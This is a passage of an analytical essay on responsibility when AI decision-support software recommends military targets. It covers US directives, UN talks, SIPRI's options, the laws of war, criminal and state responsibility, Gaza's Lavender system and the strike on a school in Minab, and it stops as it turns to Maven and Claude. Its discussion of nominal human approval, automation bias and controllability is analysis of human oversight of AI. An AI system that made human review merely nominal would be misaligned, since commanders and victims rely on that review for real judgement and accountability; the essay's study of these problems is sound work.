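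Whether they apply depends on where the software is installed. The directive excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". It does cover semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. Under the directive, these weapons may identify potential targets, cue them to operators and prioritise selected ones. The officer's software does much of this, and the directive would apply if it were built into an armed drone. But the software runs on a computer in a targeting cell and the officer passes the result to an aircraft, so the directive probably doesn't apply, although lawyers could argue about what counts as part of a weapon system. The strictest safeguard, approval by three senior officials before development and again before fielding, applies only to autonomous weapons, not semi-autonomous ones, and some defensive autonomous weapons are exempt.

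Some American rules do cover decision support. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive reproduces, are worded to cover its AI capabilities in general, and under them personnel remain responsible for using those capabilities. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) also covers AI across national security work and requires it to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and correct the system when necessary. The officer's software could meet this definition if analysts studied each month's strikes and adjusted the model, even though she had no real chance to judge any of the strikes.

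The same memorandum, dated 5 June 2026, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and a review every year, so the 2023 wording may already be out of date. Congress may also write the standard into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, a Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill repeats the phrase about appropriate judgement and adds that relevant systems must let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The effect on target lists would depend on which systems count as relevant.

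A United Nations group of governmental experts has discussed autonomous weapons since 2016 under a treaty on conventional weapons. Blanchard and Bruun explain that its mandate covers only "emerging technologies in the area of lethal autonomous weapon systems". The group broadly supports measures such as a responsible chain of command, audit trails and ways to investigate harmful incidents. These would suit the officer's software well, but the mandate doesn't cover it. The talks also haven't produced a treaty. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that the UN wanted a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons by 2026, and blames the failure partly on disagreement about how to define them.

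Broader statements do cover decision support. In 2024 the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on military AI, and a series of intergovernmental summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produced a "Blueprint for action". Blanchard and Bruun cite both for the principle that responsibility rests with humans and that nobody can transfer it to a machine. They apply this principle to both classes of system.

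These texts are compatible with both uses of "it is only a tool". A government can endorse the principle that humans answer for what they do with AI, and also hold that the detailed rules on autonomous weapons do not apply to software that only advises, without contradicting anything it has signed. The officer is then responsible, but the rules on testing, displays and training that might have put her in a position to bear that responsibility do not apply.

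### SIPRI's comparison

Blanchard and Bruun compared autonomous weapons with decision-support systems in June 2025 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). They divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, developing targets, carrying out the mission and assessing the results. Autonomous weapons act only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can contribute to all four, although their use in setting goals is still mostly aspirational. They can therefore influence more of the targeting process than autonomous weapons do, even though they formally decide nothing.

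The legal concerns also differ. The user of an autonomous weapon assesses an attack before activating the weapon, and the facts may change before it strikes. The user of a support system makes the assessment with the system's help, so the concern is how far she may rely on its output. Both problems arise in the officer's case, because the output she relied on was out of date. It is also unsettled whether armies must conduct legal reviews of support software as they do for new weapons.

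Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can turn a support system into a "de facto" autonomous weapon, with an operator who passively approves whatever it recommends. How close a system comes to this depends on the surroundings in which an army uses it, on whether it has a direct connection to a weapon, and on who may authorise its use and under what conditions. They offer governments three options:

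| Option | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add decision support to the talks on autonomous weapons | Diplomats can draw on a decade of work about humans and machines in targeting | The talks avoid singling out AI, and would have to cover either very few support systems or far too many |
| Start a separate process | It could also deal with data collection, surveillance and human rights | It takes time, money and new expertise, and might produce rules that conflict with those for autonomous weapons |
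| Take no specific approach | Governments can discuss military AI flexibly and as a whole | General statements give little detail on the risks of decision support |

They think the evidence could justify any of these, and they leave the choice to politics, though they recommend that states at least consider a separate process. Governments could deal with the worst cases sooner with a narrower rule that treats a support system as an autonomous weapon if its users passively approve its recommendations. The officer's list would then need the same senior approval as a weapon that fires by itself, unless the army could show that its officers were really judging the entries.

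Others would change how the software is classified. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the software "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Just Security calls only for clearer categories. It finds it unclear, for example, how the Pentagon's definitions would classify what the company Scale AI calls "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan several steps ahead and propose courses of action to commanders.

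### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A commercial dispute in February 2026 partly concerned the same boundary. The Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, over issues including the model's use in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have allowed "any lawful use", according to the Arms Control Association. During the US-Iran war that year, however, Claude was already running in the Maven Smart System, which Summers says helped generate and prioritise targets at a pace nobody could have imagined five years earlier.

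The limit on autonomous weapons would not have covered this use, in which the model helped people choose what to attack. There is a practical case for drawing the line at autonomous weapons, because a contract can forbid a customer to let the model fire weapons by itself, and it is fairly clear what would break that rule. A vendor would find it much harder to check whether officers think carefully about each recommendation. But a developer could ask for something measurable, such as a minimum review time or the results of tests with planted errors.

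Four months later, the White House memorandum took the opposite position. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

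This moves responsibility towards the government. A developer that cannot stop a use has less control over it and deserves less of the blame, although it still has to tell the customer what the model does badly. The memorandum could also help with tracing, because it bars vendors from materially modifying a system without the government's knowledge and approval. This would limit the "tinkering" that Klonowska described. If the army has to approve each change, a general will find it harder to say that his test report covered an earlier version.

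### Vagueness, accuracy and false comfort

Critics say these standards are too vague to constrain anyone. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the new version of the directive a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the 2012 version. The new version keeps the earlier phrase about appropriate judgement. Just Security finds no agreed definition of that phrase and considers "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous. The vagueness is deliberate. The United States told the UN in 2016 that the right level of judgement depends on the environment in which a weapon operates.

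Some flexibility is reasonable, since defending a ship under missile attack and reviewing a list of buildings to strike call for different procedures. Vague legal standards such as "reasonable care" are workable because courts gradually settle what they require. The Pentagon, however, both applies its directive and has to comply with it. It could make the standard more precise by specifying, for each system, how much time an operator needs, what evidence she must see and how many planted errors she should catch. Tracking and tracing help to choose such measures, but people can still dispute whose reasons a system should track and how reliably.

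Control may also make attacks less accurate. If about five of the forty entries on her list are false, an officer who rejects eight at random will on average remove one false target and seven real ones. Simpson's argument that commanders should defer to software that outperforms them seems strong here. The judges in Green's survey who overruled recommendations to release defendants also show that a human veto can do harm.

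But this is an argument against uninformed vetoes, which tracking doesn't require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't require a human to approve each attack. A machine that reliably responded to the right facts and reasons might satisfy tracking better than a tired officer would, provided that some person still satisfied tracing. If the officer's screen showed how old the evidence was, she could reject the entries most likely to be false, and her control would improve accuracy. The remaining drawback is mostly the time this takes. Summers thinks Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed. He wants governments to redesign it and to agree now on which judgements should remain human.

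A more troubling objection is that approval can make a strike look legitimate when nobody controlled it. The officer's name in the log suggests that someone weighed the evidence. Without that name, people might ask sooner who chose the software and the three-minute limit, so nominal approval may be worse than none. Green's demand for evidence that oversight works would help if someone outside the unit ran the test, since a commander who depends on the software has little reason to look for evidence that oversight is failing.

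### Control before the attack

Much of the control over an attack can come before it begins, through design, testing, training and rules of engagement, the orders that define when soldiers may use force. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a disagreement over whether this is enough. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, holds that a human must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda replies that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, when they decide where and how to use a weapon.

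Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the attack in time or space, but they don't think a procedure guarantees it. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, who lists what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, how robust its software is against enemy tampering, and how well its operators are trained. A general can be formally responsible for all this without understanding it. Commanders therefore need training in what the machine can and cannot do, and designers should make it possible for users to check this.

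The officer's army could have prevented the strike by ordering that no building enter the queue unless someone had observed military activity there in the past 24 hours. It could also have limited the software to areas with few civilians, much as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot safely share the road with cyclists. Either rule would have given the people who made it more control over the outcome than the officer had in her three minutes.

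Control exercised in advance can still go out of date. In a hypothetical from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one, or whether the commander who approved an attack on the formation would be responsible for what they hit. Directive 3000.09 partly addresses this problem for weapons. A weapon that cannot complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or return to the operator for further input. The directive does not apply this rule to a separate list of recommended targets, where an entry can stay in the queue for nine days after the enemy has left.

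## The law of war when a commander relies on a recommendation

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies to the strike even if no rule on autonomous weapons covers the officer's list. It places duties on states and people, who cannot pass them to software. Its main text on attacks is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not ratified it, but they must follow the rules in it that are also customary law, meaning rules that states generally observe and accept as law.

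Under the rule of distinction, soldiers may attack only combatants and military objectives, not civilians or their homes. The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a lawful target if the attack would do excessive harm to civilians. Article 57 adds a duty of precaution, which requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

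### Everything feasible

Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, observes that lawyers discussing the duty to verify targets have mostly focused on the person at the screen, who may have too little time or trust the machine too much. He also examines the steps before that point. Someone decides which kinds of people or objects are lawful targets, chooses a method of telling them apart from civilians, and picks the features to look for. Soldiers and software then sort the candidates, identify a target and locate it.

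Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies to all of these stages, because a mistake at any of them can kill civilians. He imagines an army that carefully establishes that a factory is a military objective, then orders its pilots to fly so high that they can't distinguish it from similar civilian factories. The legal work protects nobody if the army is allowed to be careless at the other stages.

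The army made its mistake before the officer's shift began, when nobody made the age of the evidence one of the features. The words "plan or decide" seem to cover the general who put the software into service and set the time limit. If so, he had his own duty to verify, and her approval doesn't fulfill it.

People can disagree about how much checking is feasible. Wolf thinks that an army must take a precaution if the benefit to civilians outweighs the military disadvantages, such as delay or danger to its own troops. Giving the officer 15 minutes per entry instead of three would lengthen her review of forty entries from two hours to ten. The delay matters, but an army can shorten it by adding reviewers. An army whose software lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, as the XVIII Airborne Corps found, would struggle to show that it couldn't spare a few more reviewers.

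According to Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), an army that deliberately cuts the time for verifying targets can't use the lack of time as an excuse. This seems right when the army can choose its own pace. But if an enemy rocket crew is about to fire, time is short under any procedure, and less checking is feasible.

### The supposed harmlessness of advice

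Dorsey and Bo argue that decision-support systems now help to identify, select and nominate targets, and can therefore limit or even exclude human involvement in decisions that matter legally. Armies often assume that these systems raise few legal problems because they only advise, which Dorsey and Bo call the systems' "perceived benignity". In *Proportionality under Pressure*, Dorsey (2025) explains the reasoning: if a human checks every recommendation, software errors don't seem critical, because the human can correct them.

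An article in the legal magazine JUSTICE defends Israel's practice by arguing that Israeli forces use AI only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, and that experts, including legal advisers, later corroborate the intelligence and review the proposed attack.

This is a good defence if the later stages use other evidence. But if the legal adviser reads a file that says "command post" because another unit copied the label from the software, the adviser is checking the software against itself. Dorsey also warns that software can generate target lists so long that staff skip verification altogether. An army that uses this defence therefore needs evidence that the checks take place and catch errors.

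### When reliance is reasonable

Lawyers judge a commander's assessment of proportionality by asking what a reasonable military commander would have done. Dorsey describes this standard as what a trained and competent commander would decide in good faith under similar conditions, with the information available at the time. Verifying a target also requires a judgement about what was reasonable, because no commander can be certain. The Protocol requires attackers to presume that a house is civilian when in doubt, but it doesn't specify how much doubt is enough.

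The officer is judged only on the information available at the time, but she can still be questioned about information she could have obtained. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, stress that commanders have a duty to seek out information reasonably available to them and may not unreasonably rely on assurances from others.

Refusing to rely on good software can also be unreasonable. *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2025) points out that automation bias is a problem only when recommendations are inaccurate, and that the greater danger when they are accurate is "undertrust", in which people reject good advice for no reason.

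The officer cannot tell from an average accuracy figure which of these dangers she faces. Suppose that 30 of her forty entries rest on fresh evidence and 3 per cent of those are false, while ten rest on old evidence and 43 per cent of those are false. About five entries are then false, which matches the overall score of 0.87. Relying on the 30 might be reasonable, but approving the other ten without a further check would not be. A reasonable commander would therefore ask how accurate the software is for the kind of entry in front of her, and a reasonable army would have measured this and put the date of the evidence on her screen.

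Routine use could lower the standard. If every officer approves entries within three minutes, a court that looks at normal practice may conclude that this is what reasonable officers do. Dorsey warns that commanders who repeatedly follow AI recommendations may lose the ability to make complex proportionality judgements themselves. She also worries about anchoring, in which a first estimate of casualties keeps influencing a commander's judgement even after new information suggests a different figure. If most commanders develop these weaknesses, a standard based on normal practice will reflect them.

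New technology can also raise the standard by making more checks feasible. A committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the war crimes tribunal wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets properly. Once software can flag old evidence, an army that leaves this feature switched off is not using the means available to it. The standard is supposed to describe what commanders ought to do, so common carelessness shouldn't lower it. But armies mostly investigate their own strikes, and investigators who follow the same routine may see nothing wrong with it.

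### Three states of mind

Breaking these rules doesn't automatically make someone a war criminal. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, generally requires both intent and knowledge for a conviction. Under Article 30, knowledge means being aware that a circumstance exists or that a result will follow in the ordinary course of events. Article 32 allows a defence of mistake of fact if, because of the mistake, the defendant lacked the required state of mind.

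Customary law is sometimes less demanding. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, notes that recklessness can be enough under it. A reckless person knows of a serious risk and unjustifiably takes it. The officer's guilt could depend on which standard a court applies:

| What the officer knows | Intent and knowledge (Article 30) | Recklessness |
|---|---|---|
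| Nothing about the software's error rate | Not guilty | Not guilty, because she is unaware of the risk |
| About one entry in eight is false | Probably not guilty | Perhaps guilty, if the risk was unjustifiable |
| An analyst has warned her that a family lives in this building | Guilty if she believes the warning | Probably guilty even if she only suspects that it is true |

The officer who doesn't know the error rate intends to bomb a command post and believes she is doing so. Perhaps she should have asked how often the software is wrong, but failing to ask is carelessness rather than intent. Scharf and Bazzy suggest that cases like hers depend on whether relying on the faulty recommendation was a "reasonable mistake of fact". Article 32 is more favorable to her, because even an unreasonable mistake can show that she lacked knowledge.

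The officer who knows the error rate is harder to judge. She thinks the label on any one building is probably right, but the chance that at least one of the forty entries is false is above 99 per cent if the errors are independent. A prosecutor could argue that she knew civilians would die in the ordinary course of events if she approved the whole list. She would reply that the charge concerns one building and that she didn't know it was a home, which probably succeeds as a defence under Article 30. The prosecutor's argument would be stronger against the general, who chose the policy for the whole list, but the prosecutor would still have to show that accepting such errors amounts to directing an attack at civilians.

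Even the warned officer has a possible defence. If she reads the analyst's message and honestly concludes that the software is more likely to be right, she still believes that she is attacking a command post. The more she trusts the software, the less likely she is to have the knowledge that the crime requires. If a court believes her, the automation bias that led her to dismiss the warning will help to acquit her. The court might not believe her, however, and could infer from the message that she did know.

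A commander who approves a recommendation honestly but carelessly is therefore usually not punished for a war crime. Her own army can still discipline her for neglecting her duty, though this is unlikely if she followed its procedure.

### Command responsibility

Superiors face a stricter standard. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander can be liable for crimes he should have known about, even if he didn't. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) lists three requirements: there must be a superior and a subordinate, the superior must have known or had reason to know of the crimes, and he must have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or repress them.

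If software could be a subordinate, its commander would be liable for carelessly failing to supervise it. Spadaro argues in *A Weapon is No Subordinate* that command responsibility presupposes a relationship between individuals, which differs from control over a weapon. A commander gives orders that a subordinate can understand, obey or defy, and can punish the subordinate or report the crime to the authorities. A commander can switch software off or have it repaired, but cannot punish it.

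Command responsibility also requires a crime by the subordinate, and software that outputs a score of 0.87 has not committed one. Heller places Russell Buchan and Nicholas Tsagourias, whose *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (2020) considers the doctrine for cyber weapons, in a small group of legal scholars who believe that autonomous weapons can act with mens rea. That view would supply the missing crime, but it is hard to see how software that produces a ranked list of buildings could have intent.

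With decision support, the general does have a human subordinate, the officer. But if her honest mistake means that she committed no crime, he is not liable under Article 28 either, even if he knew far more about the software's faults than she did and was far more careless. A prosecutor could use Article 28 against him for failing to prevent or punish the attack only if she knew that the house was a home when she attacked it.

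### Digital subordinates and co-perpetrators

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to treat decision-support systems as "digital subordinates". Commanders normally have to train subordinates, intervene to prevent violations and discipline offenders. For software, training would mean designing and testing it to comply with the law, and intervening would mean monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. Discipline would fall on the people responsible for the software. Scharf and Bazzy also count developers, procurement officers and operators as commanders of a sort, because each has some authority over how the software works.

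The proposal identifies the right people, and courts could adopt it without a new treaty, which governments would be reluctant to negotiate. The "should have known" standard would also give commanders a reason to learn about the software's faults.

However, Scharf and Bazzy's proposal doesn't answer Spadaro's objection. They say that the software has no agency or intent, so it can't commit the crime that its commander allegedly failed to prevent. They also stretch the idea of command very far. A programmer may have more influence than the general over which buildings reach the queue, but she can't order soldiers to stop shooting. The Rome Statute also forbids courts to extend the definition of a crime by analogy, and defence lawyers would argue that treating software as a subordinate is very similar.

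Scharf and Bazzy also propose treating the software as a "digital co-perpetrator" and the humans as its accessories. They rely on the case of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader whom prosecutors charged as a principal in an attack on the village of Bogoro. In 2014 the International Criminal Court instead convicted him as an accessory, because he had knowingly made a significant contribution, partly by providing weapons, to a group that was committing crimes. Scharf and Bazzy argue that people who knowingly contribute to a dangerous targeting system could be liable in the same way.

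But the people Katanga helped were humans who meant to commit crimes. The officer, the engineer and the general have no such group to assist if everyone believes that the targets are lawful. Scharf and Bazzy also compare the software to Katanga himself, because both make attacks possible without carrying them out. That comparison makes the software the accessory and the human attackers the principals, which brings back the original problem of the officer's honest mistake. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend liability to people who only "should have known", which goes beyond the knowing contribution in Katanga's case.

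Existing law is simpler to apply to a commander who knows that a strike would hit civilians. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through another person, even if that other person isn't criminally responsible. If a general knows that a family lives in a building and lets an officer who doesn't know this approve a strike on it, he is using her to commit the crime. A court can convict him without treating the AI system as his subordinate.

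In Heller's example, a weapon mistakes police uniforms for military ones. The programmer knew about the fault, but the officer who activates the weapon does not. Heller thinks that the programmer could be convicted of aiding and abetting. That charge is awkward if the officer committed no crime for him to aid. Charging him with committing the crime through her may fit better, provided that he had the necessary intent. Neither charge covers carelessness, which is the problem that Scharf and Bazzy set out to solve. Closing that gap would take a new offence of carelessly fielding or supervising such systems, which would not rely on the fiction that the software is a soldier.

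### Human mistakes also go unpunished

Heller, who also advises the International Criminal Court's prosecutor on war crimes, thinks critics of autonomous weapons exaggerate the gap. Human soldiers often make honest mistakes, and the law doesn't punish those either. A soldier who honestly mistakes a vehicle for an enemy tank and attacks it commits no war crime, nor does one whose normally reliable missile malfunctions. Heller cites an estimate that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification. He thinks an accountability gap is a reason to ban a weapon only if it is larger than the one human soldiers already leave.

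He also argues that having many people involved can make it easier to hold someone accountable. A prosecutor needs only one person with the required state of mind, and a long chain of programmers, testers and commanders includes more people who might have it. An operator who keeps using a weapon after it has unpredictably broken the law can hardly claim not to have known the risk. But this works only if one person knows enough. The engineer may know that old evidence makes the software unreliable, while only an analyst knows that this entry is nine days old. A court can't combine their knowledge to find that either of them had the required state of mind.

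In her 2025 reply *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, Bo disputes the comparison between humans and autonomous weapon systems (AWS). Most armies plan to use humans and machines together, so their errors are hard to separate. People choose the training data and the assumptions behind a target profile, and the resulting recommendations influence other people's choices. She also objects that there are no clear figures on human targeting errors to compare with the machine's.

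Bo agrees that mistakes in war already go mostly unpunished, but denies that this is inevitable. She attributes it partly to laws that mainly criminalise intended harm, and partly to a lack of political will and a belief that some mistakes are bound to happen. She cites the legal scholar Oona Hathaway and the journalist Azmat Khan to describe how everyone in a targeting process can blame someone else, and AI adds more people to that process. The analyst who estimates casualties feels the commander demanded an unrealistic figure, while the commander believes he acted on good information.

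Bo knew of no prosecution for a war crime committed with an autonomous weapon or AI-enabled targeting, so she could only predict what courts would do. She expects them to pay more attention to failures of supervision and to whether people knew of the risks. She also fears courts may blame the nearest operator, as people have often done after accidents involving automated aircraft. Her prediction is plausible for national courts, but Article 30 is an obstacle at the International Criminal Court.

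Heller's 2025 rejoinder accepts that armies will often combine humans with machines. He says that whether decision support helps or hampers its users is an empirical question, though he finds Israel's reliance on such systems concerning. He would require a state that wants to use an autonomous weapon to show that the weapon complies with the law at least as well as human soldiers would. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US Defense Department institute in Hawaii, takes a similar view. It treats AI as the latest step in a long history of fighting from a distance and says that this step doesn't fundamentally alter the morality of war.

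Heller's test is fair, but more accurate software can still fail it. Suppose that officers without software find ten targets a night and two are false, while officers with it approve forty and five are false. The software has cut the error rate from 20 to 13 per cent, yet more than twice as many strikes hit the wrong place, and nobody is held responsible for them. An army could reply that the extra strikes shorten the war, but it would have to show that they do.

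A soldier who mistakes one vehicle for a tank may never do so again, but software that doesn't account for the age of its evidence will keep making the same error until someone corrects it. The first false entry may be an accident. By the fiftieth, someone has had the chance to notice the pattern, and the comparison with one soldier's mistake in the heat of battle is no longer convincing. Bo is right that the law could punish neglect of a repeated error without punishing every honest mistake.

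### State responsibility

The state can be responsible for a strike even if no individual is found guilty. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces. The officer and the pilot belong to those forces, so their strike is the state's act regardless of what software they used, who made it, or whether it is called a tool.

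State responsibility can also cover faults that several people share. If the engineer, the officer and the general each knew too little to be guilty of a crime, but their army failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, the state has still broken Article 57.

But the state is responsible only if it broke a rule. Article 57 requires effort, not perfect results, so a state that took every feasible precaution may have done nothing unlawful even though the family died. Even if the state is held responsible, the relatives don't learn from that who was to blame, and any compensation comes from public funds.

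Enforcement is the greater weakness. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and individuals can't bring cases there. In 2012 the court ruled that Germany was immune in Italian courts from claims over crimes German forces committed in the Second World War. If relatives sue in the attacking state's own courts, judges may be unwilling to review military operations.

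Relatives also need evidence, and the attacking state holds most of it. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, report that four and a half months after American forces bombed a school in Minab, Iran, the US Defense Department had still not issued an official statement. By withholding evidence, a state can prevent anyone from proving what its forces did, even if it accepts in principle that it is responsible for them.

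### Is a recommendation system a means of warfare?

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I applies before any attack. It requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. States carry out these reviews themselves, and Heller insists that they must not leave this work to the companies that sell the technology.

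Lawyers disagree about whether decision support falls under this rule. Scharf and Bazzy write that military digital tools don't count as weapons under the Geneva Conventions, but still hold that targeting software needs a legal review. They also note that Israel isn't bound by Article 36 because it hasn't ratified the Protocol, and they find no customary rule requiring Israel to review such technology.

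The argument against including decision-support software in weapons reviews is that it destroys nothing. Armies also use maps, binoculars and spreadsheets to choose targets, and nobody expects a formal weapons review of each. If every program that informs an attack were a means of warfare, the review duty would cover much of an army's ordinary office software.

Article 36 covers methods of warfare as well as weapons. Sorting thousands of buildings by statistical resemblance and bombing those with high scores can naturally be called a method of warfare, even if the software itself is not a weapon. A workable test would be whether a change in the software could change whom the army attacks without anyone making a new judgement about the target. The officer's list would meet this test, but a map viewer normally would not. The result would also depend on how the army uses the software, because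 a list that analysts investigate from scratch has less influence than one that officers approve in three minutes.

Because engineers keep changing the software, the army would need to repeat the review done before purchase after any change that could affect which targets appear. Otherwise, the lawyer may have approved a version that used only fresh evidence, while the officer works with a later one that keeps entries for weeks. Human Rights Watch adds that AI systems are hard to test by traditional methods, and argues that an army can't comply with the law if it fields a system whose behaviour it doesn't understand well enough.

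Bo reports a suggestion by the international lawyer Paola Gaeta that the individuals who study or acquire a weapon, long before the officer's shift, could also be criminally responsible for a serious failure to determine whether it is lawful. This depends on reading Article 36, which places a duty on states, as placing one on individuals too.

Even if an army successfully argues that its software is neither a means nor a method of warfare, and so avoids the formal review, it still needs to know how well the software performs. On Wolf's reading of Article 57, choosing software over human analysts is a choice about how to verify targets. The army can't tell whether that choice was a feasible precaution or a dangerous shortcut until it has measured how often each method mistakes a home for a command post.

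## Two military cases: Gaza and the school at Minab

Israel's army reportedly measured how often one of its targeting systems was wrong, and used it anyway. In April 2024 the news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. According to these officers, a system called Lavender flagged about 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and another called the Gospel recommended buildings to attack. They said Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases and that some reviews took about 20 seconds. The Israeli military replied that such systems are merely tools for analysts.

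Both accounts allow for a person approving each target, but they differ on what that person did. If an analyst examined separate evidence about every name, the military's reply is a good one. If each review took 20 seconds, five people could have worked through all 37,000 names in about a week, and at the reported error rate some 3,700 of those names were wrong. Approval would then have been nominal. Although the reply mentions only the analysts, most of the responsibility would lie with the commanders who knew the error rate and authorised the procedure.

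The legal scholar Crootof (2026) adds in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that people tend to read ambiguous information as confirming what they expect, and that AI can multiply the resulting mistakes. Israel reportedly used AI to identify potential targets in Gaza. Crootof's main subject, however, is an American strike on an Iranian school, about which much more is public.

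### The strike on the school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible. The school stood on the same block as a base of the Revolutionary Guard's navy and had once been part of it. Satellite images show that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. They also show that the watchtowers were gone and that the school had three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls.

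Classes were in session that Saturday. When the staff heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began calling parents to collect their children, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). One father who came for his son offered a lift to two young relatives, who said their own father was on his way. He left with his son for the supermarket and heard the explosions ten minutes later.

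Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. The best-supported figures are at the lower end, because they are based on named victims. Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian harm in war, identified 157 of the dead, 123 of them children, and puts the upper limit at 168. Minab's prosecutor announced a final toll of 156 in April, down from an earlier 168. His total includes 120 pupils, 26 teachers and a six-month-old foetus. In March Iranian officials said at least 175 people had died, and many Western reports still use that number. The prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils, although many Western reports describe the school as a girls' school.

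### How the school stayed on the target list

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which helps develop targets for the US armed forces, gave Central Command, the headquarters running the war, an entry that labelled the school at Minab as a military target. Officers there used the outdated data to create the coordinates for the strike. The school had been separate from the base for about ten years, while the command post in the invented case of the officer in the targeting cell had been gone for nine days.

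The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, summarising a Los Angeles Times investigation, says an analyst recorded the changes at the site in 2019. But the analyst used a digital tool that had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Others reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

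The agency's managers seem to have known about the general problem. A former DIA analyst told a Sky documentary, cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. By the same account, analysts repeatedly warned their seniors that some records had gone years without review, but the agency's leadership considered the level of maintenance acceptable.

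Senior commanders may also have known that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was severely out of date. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (CNN) that they bypassed warnings about this in the databases. Two sources told CNN that the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. Both sources are anonymous, and the Pentagon has not published anything that would confirm or refute their account.

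An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that the people who developed the target did not know the building was a school. That is compatible with the warnings CNN describes, which concerned old intelligence in general. A commander could know that many entries were out of date without knowing which ones were wrong. The 2019 analyst knew about this building but had no part in the strike. If blame requires foresight of this particular harm, perhaps nobody who approved the attack is to blame. But the commanders who set the warnings aside are to blame if it is enough to know that some buildings on the list probably no longer housed what the database said.

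The commanders also have a weaker excuse than the invented officer, because they had ways to check. According to The New York Times, intelligence officers are supposed to update old DIA data with recent satellite imagery from another agency. An optional procedure called target vetting also tests the intelligence behind a target. It isn't clear whether anyone requested it here, though a former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable. Even a web search might have been enough, since Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings, according to Albergotti (2026) in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

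Some of the people who might have caught the mistake had lost their jobs. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had cut the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which Congress ordered the Pentagon to create in 2022. Wes Bryant, who worked there, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped its work on updating the lists of schools, hospitals and other sites that American forces must not strike. He added that those lists were already known to be out of date, so the cuts didn't cause the problem, but they did remove people who were trying to fix it.

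### What Maven and Claude did

Palantir's Maven Smart System was central to the wider campaign. It generates possible targets, matches them with munitions and assesses the damage afterwards, according to Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026). O'Connor's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets with its help in the first 24 hours, and about 13,000 within roughly a month.

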